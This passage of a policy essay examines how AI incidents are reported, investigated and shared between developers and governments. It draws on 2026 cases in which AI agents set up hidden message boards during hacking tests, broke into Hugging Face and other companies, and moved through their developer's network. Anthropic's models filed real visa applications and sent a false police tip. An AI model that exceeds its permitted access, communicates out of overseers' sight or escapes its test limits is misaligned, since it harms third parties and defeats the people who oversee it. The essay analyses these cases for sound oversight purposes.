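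Fischer and Presta think companies currently face little liability for these break-ins, because the main US computer crime law requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a system without permission. But company lawyers have to consider how a court might rule in several years, so they may still advise their clients to write down as little as possible.

Advice of that kind has become riskier. On 3 December 2026 the US attorney general, Todd Blanche, told federal prosecutors in a memo to consider whether a company's records allow a reliable account of what its AI system did, and of the human instructions, decisions and warnings around it. *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (Robinson, 2026) notes that the memo creates no new legal duty and requires no particular way of keeping records. The memo gives companies a reason to keep evidence but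 does not protect them if they hand it over.

In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposed that companies should not face liability for taking part in the reporting scheme, but should face penalties if they misreport negligently or deliberately.

Protecting a report is very different from protecting the conduct it describes. A safe harbour that limits a company's liability for its conduct could make accidents more likely even as it made reports more honest, because a company that bears only part of a loss will accept more risk before it pauses. A narrower rule would keep the report out of court but let victims use the company's logs, emails and witnesses. This would reassure companies less, and some would still not report incidents.

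Aviation is an imperfect model for AI incident reporting. Its protections for people who report mostly help individual pilots who broke a rule by accident, and those pilots risk their own lives if the danger continues. An AI developer decides how much to spend on safety, and much of the harm may fall on others.

Legal protection for cybersecurity reports also has a discouraging record, since many participants left the US government's automated sharing service while the protection was in force.

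GovAI recommends only a pilot, which seems right given how little anyone knows. A regulator could start by protecting reports of near misses, since these have no victims who could lose out from the protection. Auditors could then search samples of developers' logs from before and after the change to see whether companies were reporting a larger share of their near misses.

### Who investigates, and who sets the scope

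OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research examine the Hugging Face attack, though it was under no general obligation to do so. But it asked them to limit their investigation to events between 7 and 13 July. That period includes the break-in but leaves out the first sighting of a message board in May, the 27 June decision to continue, the security response of 5 July, and the six days after 13 July when agents were moving through OpenAI's own network. An investigator confined to those dates could learn a lot about how the agents behaved, but much less about why people at OpenAI had not stopped them.

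According to Johnson, critics complain that OpenAI and Anthropic rely too heavily on a few little-known organisations, such as METR and Redwood, and ask why the companies don't hire established cybersecurity firms. Those firms have more experience of tracing intrusions, but they may know less about why a model behaves as it does, which is the harder question here. They would also have had the same difficulty if their client had chosen the dates.

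The main advantage of official investigators, such as those who examined 9/11 and the Washington collision, is their power to decide what to look at. The October guidance recommends independent auditors, but companies do not have to accept them. GovAI notes that the EU does not require an outside investigation either.

An investigator with full access would still judge the on-call staff with hindsight, so it should also review a few alerts from the same weeks that did not lead to incidents. If staff had correctly dismissed 50 similar alerts, their decision on 27 June would look more reasonable, and the remedy would be a way to check such alerts with less effort.

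### Checking that the problem is fixed

Earlier inquiries support GovAI's last recommendation. The US government took no action on most of the intelligence reforms proposed in the decade before September 2001, and the aviation regulator did not adopt changes recommended for the helicopter route near Washington.

A check on repairs should cover the agents' behavior as well as the service they misused. An inspector who checked only the service at OpenAI on 7 July would have found it repaired, but by the next day the agents had another message board. A better check would be to rerun the test under close watch and see whether the agents still tried to communicate.

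GovAI's proposal concerns follow-up by developers, but those who receive reports need a deadline too. California must review a report, but SB 53 does not require it to tell the developer, or anyone else, what it concluded. Lawmakers could require the office that receives a report to state in writing, within a set period, what it will do, even if it plans to do nothing. Article 73's seven-day limit for national authorities is the closest existing rule. A deadline may produce hurried and empty replies if the office lacks people who understand the reports, which is why IAPS also wanted governments to pay for that expertise.

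### Reports from people outside the company

Developers are often not the first to notice what their systems have done. Hugging Face found the July break-in before OpenAI did, and outside researchers uncovered the wiki posts. California lets members of the public report incidents, but its emergency office can choose whether to review their reports, while it has to review reports from developers. Under the October guidance, developers should set up their own reporting channel for people their agents have affected.

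Outsiders have trouble knowing whom to tell about an incident. A company under attack may see only an unfamiliar internet address, which is why GovAI wants agents to be easier to trace. Responsibility can also be unclear when several companies are involved. According to Fischer and Presta, Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a test run by an outside laboratory, and Google told the public nearly two months later, after a newspaper asked. In such a case, the developer and the laboratory may each expect the other to report. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which summarises a meeting of more than 400 participants, lists evidence collection and the division of responsibility among developers, deployers and users as areas for future work. Sidhu and colleagues' list of open problems adds that "incident" still has no agreed definition.

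Public health researchers can measure a problem without waiting for reports, as Cardiff's evaluators did by counting injured people at the hospital. The equivalent for AI agents would be to review a random sample of their runs. If agents break out of their limits in one run in 10,000, a sample of 30,000 runs has about a 95% chance of including at least one case, though reviewers would still have to recognise it.

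A sample would rarely include the run that is about to cause harm, so it cannot replace alarms and rapid reports. But regulators could use it to check how complete the reports they receive are. If a developer reports ten breakouts in a year and the estimate from the sample is about a thousand, most of the information is still missing. If the two figures agree and similar breakouts keep happening, the developer and the regulator already have the information, and another reporting duty is unlikely to help.

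## Channels between AI developers and governments

Most reporting rules apply only after an incident. Developers and governments have also set up standing arrangements to warn each other earlier, including testing agreements, shared alerts and regular meetings. Almost all are voluntary, and several began only in autumn 2026. Some warnings go to people who can respond at once, while others go to people who can do little except pass them on.

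### Where the idea came from

In 2024, researchers began to propose early-warning systems for AI. A developer would usually be the first to learn that its new model could, for example, write working cyberattacks, but it was unclear whom the developer should tell. Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024), in *Message Incoming*, asked whether such a company would "tell the world, confidentially notify the government, or quietly patch it up". They proposed a voluntary national hub to collect reports of failures, accidents and security breaches and share them with the federal government. Noam Kolt and colleagues, in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, wanted developers to inform other companies and civil society as well as government.

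Another design from that year puts a coordinator between "finders", who discover a dangerous capability, and "defenders", who can protect people from it. The aim is to give defenders as much time as possible before the public learns of the capability.

Suppose a developer finds that its model can break into booking software that many hospitals use, and that a fix exists. Even if the government cannot stop the model's release, a warning gives the hospitals time to install the fix. If half of the remaining vulnerable hospitals install it every 20 days, 30 days' notice will protect about 65% of them before the release. If the coordinator spends ten of those days deciding whom to tell, the figure falls to 50%.

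Under a different proposal, a developer would write down why a model does not threaten national security before releasing it, and an "incident" would be any event that weakens one of those claims. The developer would have 24 hours to tell a government agency, which could coordinate an emergency response and investigate. Unlike a threshold based on harm, this definition covers events that should make someone reconsider the decision to release the model. But developers would write these claims only before a public release, so there might be none yet for a model that escapes during an internal test.

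### Testing before release

In August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. The institute sends its findings to the developer and suggests improvements. The UK's AI Security Institute also tests models by agreement with their developers. These agreements do not let either institute stop a release.

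The US institute is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that it has no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. OpenAI has spent more than $500,000 a day reviewing data about its own agents' attacks, and CAISSI's annual budget would pay for less than three weeks of that work.

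CAISI has also stopped publishing its research, and in August Congress began asking why. Publication mattered because the center cannot give orders, but others can act on what it publishes. A business that reads a worrying test result can decline to buy the model, and another developer can check its own models for the same problem. If only the developer and a few officials see the result, nothing will happen unless they choose to act.

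A second route opened in June 2026, when President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. According to Ropes & Gray's *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), the order provides for classified testing by the National Security Agency and lets the government review a model before release. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers to allow up to 30 days for this review. The scheme is voluntary, so its main value is probably the time it gives defenders. That value depends on whether officials can share the findings with them, because a hospital's technical staff, for example, will seldom be cleared to read classified results.

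### Sharing between companies

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023. In March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information about flaws in their models, threats against them and capabilities of concern. The recipients are competing developers, who can change their own models the same day without asking permission. If one company finds a way around the safeguards on several models, telling the other members is probably the fastest way to get all of them fixed. But members share this information privately, so outsiders can hardly tell how often a warning has led to a change.

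Companies that AI might be used to attack need warnings too. In some industries, such as banking, companies pool reports of attacks through an information sharing and analysis centre. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a centre of this kind for AI security, led by the Department of Homeland Security. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) listed dedicated systems for sharing threats and incidents as still to be built.

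In a survey of more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society about what would do most for AI security, information and incident sharing came second for importance but sixth for cost-effectiveness. Planning how to respond to incidents came third for cost-effectiveness, which suggests that a government with little money should write a response plan before it builds a channel for sharing information. These are the opinions of a small group, though, and some of the survey's authors work for companies that sell AI security services. The government's automated cyber-threat service lost most of its participants, which is a reason to decide who will use a new centre's information before building the centre.

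### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. A company monitors its models, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

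Under the accord, warnings therefore go to each company's board and not to the government. A board is in some ways a good recipient, because it can stop a test or dismiss an executive without first having to persuade a court. But it answers to shareholders, and much of the harm from an accident may fall on other people.

Boards also meet too rarely to deal with urgent warnings. OpenAI's on-call staff found their agents' message board 14 days before the agents began breaking into Hugging Face. A board committee that met every three months would have about a 15% chance of meeting within those 14 days. A committee could still help by deciding in advance when staff must stop a test.

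On 3 December, the companies agreed to dates for carrying out the accord. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a team of its own staff to check how safe its models are |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a timetable for technical safety controls |
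| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum standards for those controls into effect |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have independent board members meet as a committee and check that it is keeping its promises |

The auditors have no deadline, so a committee that meets in January may have no audit to read. The pledges are still voluntary, and ABC News reported in November that the administration had not said how it would monitor them. Public dates will at least let outsiders see whether a company has missed one, but it is much easier to verify that a company has hired an auditor than that it acts on the auditor's findings.

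The December meeting also dealt with the possible danger from AI companies' recent discoveries affecting cryptography, the mathematics that protects secret messages and payments. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that officials and companies "reiterated the government's assessment" that these discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat. Whether or not that assessment is right, the statement told banks and other users of cryptography what the government had concluded, a step that reporting systems often leave out.

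### Reporting to the task force

The administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is building a channel for developers to report incidents to the government. It began when Anthropic told the government in early October about several things its models had done during testing, including filing 20 incomplete applications on a real State Department visa site. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) describes the administration's response as a more active stance. The task force announced that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm.

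*Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) calls this the task force's first "action", in quotation marks. That caution is reasonable, because no federal law generally requires such disclosure. The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting on 15 October, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). It adopted its charter, which gives it until about 12 February 2027 to settle how the government should handle AI. It also asked the president's science advisers for a report on three areas of risk, including the control of models, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026).

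Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the task force. One of his deputies on the task force, Emil Michael, the defence undersecretary for research and engineering, is responsible for designing the process by which developers will report. The process is meant to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) and other problems. In mid-November, Michael described progress on national reporting standards, according to *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026). None of the dates announced in December concerned this process.

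The incidents that prompted the channel help show what it could achieve. Anthropic's model filed the visa applications in May and August, and the State Department processed none of them. If Anthropic had noticed the first ones in May, it could have prevented those in August without the government's help. One of its models also sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. The police needed to know that the tip was false, and a report to the Defense Department would have reached them only if somebody there forwarded it. A developer should therefore tell both the affected organisation and the government directly. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) lists these as separate steps.

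A central office would have been more useful in the Hugging Face case. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed that somebody had attacked it. If a federal official had already had a report from June about OpenAI's agents setting up a message board during hacking tests, that official might have phoned OpenAI the same day, three days before the company's own alert. This is the best argument for sending near misses to one place, because neither company could have made the connection from what it knew. But OpenAI would have had to report an event its staff had judged harmless, and the official would have had to remember it three weeks later.

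The task force has also discussed how banks, energy companies and emergency services could report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences. These organizations will sometimes be the first to see what an escaped agent is doing, as Hugging Face was.

Some doubt that the task force is equipped for this work. Geller (2026) pointed out in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA had no visible part in the project. CISA already exchanges warnings with private companies, so leaving it out would add a step between a warning and the people who need it. The agency did help write the October guidance, which sets up channels for reporting incidents and near misses to NIST, the NSA and CISA. A developer may soon be able to report the same event to all three, to Michael's new system and to California. Unless one of them is responsible for replying, each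 could assume that another is dealing with it, as agencies did with the hijackers in Kuala Lumpur.

### Alerts in Paris and reforms in Canberra

On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web, they promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

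Unlike a confidential report, an alert sent to every signatory at once could give developers common knowledge of a danger. In the game where two developers would each pause only if the other did, this helps because each would know that the other had also heard. But a signatory still has reason to worry about competitors that have not signed, and an alert does not commit anyone to respond. Without a deadline, it may also arrive too late to be useful.

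Australia is changing its arrangements because a warning came late and was then passed on slowly. Information Age reports that the Medicare breach led to a government taskforce and a rapid review by agencies, and strengthened the case for an AI safety law that the government hopes to introduce in 2027.

OpenAI had a record of the breach for 29 days before it wrote to Services Australia, and senior offices took another nine days to hear about it. A law could easily fix only the developer's part of this delay. A 72-hour deadline for developers would have cut the total from 38 days to 12, nine of them due to the government. If OpenAI's message had also gone to a duty officer with instructions to inform senior offices within a day, the total would have been four days. The government can arrange this without a new law or any company's cooperation.

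### What the recipients can do

| Channel | What flows, and in which direction | Who receives it | What the recipient can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing agreements | Models go to the institutes, and findings go back | The US and UK institutes, then the developer | The institutes can advise; the developer can change or delay the model |
| June 2026 order | Developers give early access to models | US government agencies | Prepare defences |
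| Frontier Model Forum | Members tell one another about flaws, threats and capabilities | Competing developers | Change their own models |
| White House accord | Staff and auditors report on safety controls | A committee of the company's board | Make the company fix the problem |
| Task force's new process | Developers warn the government of incidents | Not yet announced | Not yet announced |
| Paris Call | Signatories share alerts | Six governments and ten companies | Whatever each can already do at home |
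| Notices to Australia | Developers report breaches | The affected agency | Repair its own systems |

In most of these channels, the recipient controls its own systems but not the developer's. It can repair a website or install a software fix, but it cannot stop a dangerous test that the developer is still running.

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% (at most seven) had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. It also found clear gaps in emergency response, learning from incidents and exchanging warnings across borders. The assessment used public information up to the end of August 2026, so it leaves out the accord and may miss confidential channels.

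The assessment looks for a published record of an incident that a government has handled. This is a better test than looking for a reporting address, since Services Australia had an address. But it doesn't fully test whether recipients can act, because a government could log a report, publish the record and do nothing else.

Future law might let officials block AI models but set a standard they could almost never meet. In October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating confidentially in Congress. The Next Web reported that the draft would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said it would rewrite a separate provision, which overrode some state laws, because the wording was "not precise enough".

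It makes sense to involve a court because blocking a model could cost a company a fortune, and an official might do it to punish a political opponent or help a competitor. But early warnings are nearly always uncertain, and "imminent" excludes more distant dangers, as it did when OpenAI's managers decided not to report the Tumbler Ridge account.

Suppose a catastrophe would do 1,000 units of harm, blocking a model would do 500, and delaying it for two weeks while experts look for the fault would do 20. If either step would prevent the catastrophe, blocking is worthwhile when the probability of catastrophe is above 50%, and a delay is worthwhile when it is above 2%. A report that raises the probability to 14% justifies the delay but not the block. If the law allows only a block, officials will be right to do nothing, and the report will be of no use to them. A better law might let officials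 order a short delay themselves and require a court's approval for anything longer.

### When the public version leaves something out

Even a recipient with enough power to act can make a poor decision if the sender withholds the most important evidence. In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (pursuing aims their developers did not intend). METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because of the company's safeguards. It also called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

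Anthropic showed METR examples that it left out of the published report. These led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A government official or customer who read only the published report would therefore have trusted the monitoring too much.

The withheld examples did not change METR's overall conclusion, and they probably would not have changed a decision about the models in use in July, because the case for those models rested on their limited abilities. But if the next model were capable enough to do serious harm, its safety would depend on monitoring, and someone who had seen the examples might insist on better monitoring before release. METR can publish its opinion but cannot delay a release, so the examples would be most useful to Anthropic's board and to whoever audits the company under the accord.

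Companies often have good reason to withhold examples of what a monitor missed, since publishing them could help somebody evade it. They can still give the full version to a reviewer who is free to say publicly whether it gives a better or worse picture than the public one. Readers then know how far to trust the public version.

### Objections to closer channels

Closer contact between companies and officials could corrupt both. ABC News reports, citing two former officials, that CAISI's staff have been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others reply that being closer to the president could bring the center attention and money. The arrangement might speed up decisions but also make the findings less trustworthy. If the center published its findings again, it would address the critics'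 fear without losing its access to the White House.

Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief AI officer, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* that the industry can regulate itself effectively, but must also work with the government and others to achieve safety and public trust. The record of 2026 supports the need for cooperation more clearly than it supports the claim about self-regulation. Constantin notes that companies often disclosed their agents' escapes weeks or months later, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them.

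Treating companies harshly when they report incidents could also discourage them from giving warnings. Just after Anthropic came forward, the task force's leaders said they would not tolerate late notification. If only the companies that come forward are publicly rebuked, staying silent will look safer. The task force could reduce this problem by being more lenient about incidents that a company reports quickly than about those that someone else discovers.

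Competition law is a smaller obstacle to sharing safety information than companies sometimes suggest. US antitrust authorities said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Telling a competitor about a flaw is very different from agreeing on prices or output. A shared danger may call for companies to pause development together, but such an agreement is harder to reconcile with competition law because it restricts what competitors sell. Companies would probably want the government's approval before making one.

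Leaks are a more serious worry. A collection of reports on how AI agents break into systems would be valuable to attackers, and every additional recipient makes a leak more likely. A short first notice, with the technical details sent only to the people making the repair, would reduce the damage from a leak. Early publicity is another risk. While Australian officials were investigating the Medicare breach, government staff worried that OpenAI would announce it before they were ready. Agreeing on a publication date in the first notice would address that worry.

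Finally, officials may receive more reports than they can read. If developers sent 1,000 reports a year and each took an analyst two days, the work would occupy about nine people full time. At an assumed cost of $250,000 per analyst, this would use almost a quarter of CAISSI's budget. A government could afford this, but it would have to choose to fund it. Otherwise the reports would accumulate, as those of close approaches near Washington's airport did.

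### What a working channel needs

Evidence from other fields suggests four requirements for warnings. A warning needs a named recipient, because dozens of people read the CIA's cables about two future hijackers and none of them had to respond. It needs a deadline that suits the danger, because FBI headquarters marked its request to find Mihdhar, one of the two, as routine, which gave the New York office 30 days. The recipient needs a planned response, because doctors used prescription databases much more once the law required them to check in specified situations. The sender needs a reply, because a CIA officer told colleagues that the FBI had received the news about Mihdhar's visa, and nobody seems to have checked.

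For a break-in by an AI agent, these requirements could fit on one page. The developer phones a national duty officer within 24 hours of discovering the break-in and gives the affected system's address, even if the developer does not yet know how the agent got in. The officer tells the system's owner within an hour. The owner takes the system offline unless that would endanger someone. The developer stops similar tests until it has checked whether other agents have done the same. Within seven days, the duty officer tells the developer what the government did, and a technical team decides whether to warn anybody else.

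Other dangers would need different versions of the plan. Taking a statistics website offline for a day does little harm, but switching off a hospital's computers could kill people. If the danger is a new capability, such as skill at designing pathogens, there is no affected system to disconnect, so the report should go to people who understand biology and can strengthen defences. Using one plan for every danger would repeat the mistake at Three Mile Island, where operators followed a standard response that did not fit the situation.

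A government can check the channel before it needs it by sending a realistic test warning without telling the recipients when to expect it. A single test would probably have shown that Services Australia read its inbox only once a day. A government could also send half of its test warnings to a shared inbox and half to a named officer, then measure how long each takes to reach someone who can respond. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for AI incidents, though it would cost far less than most of the systems now being built.
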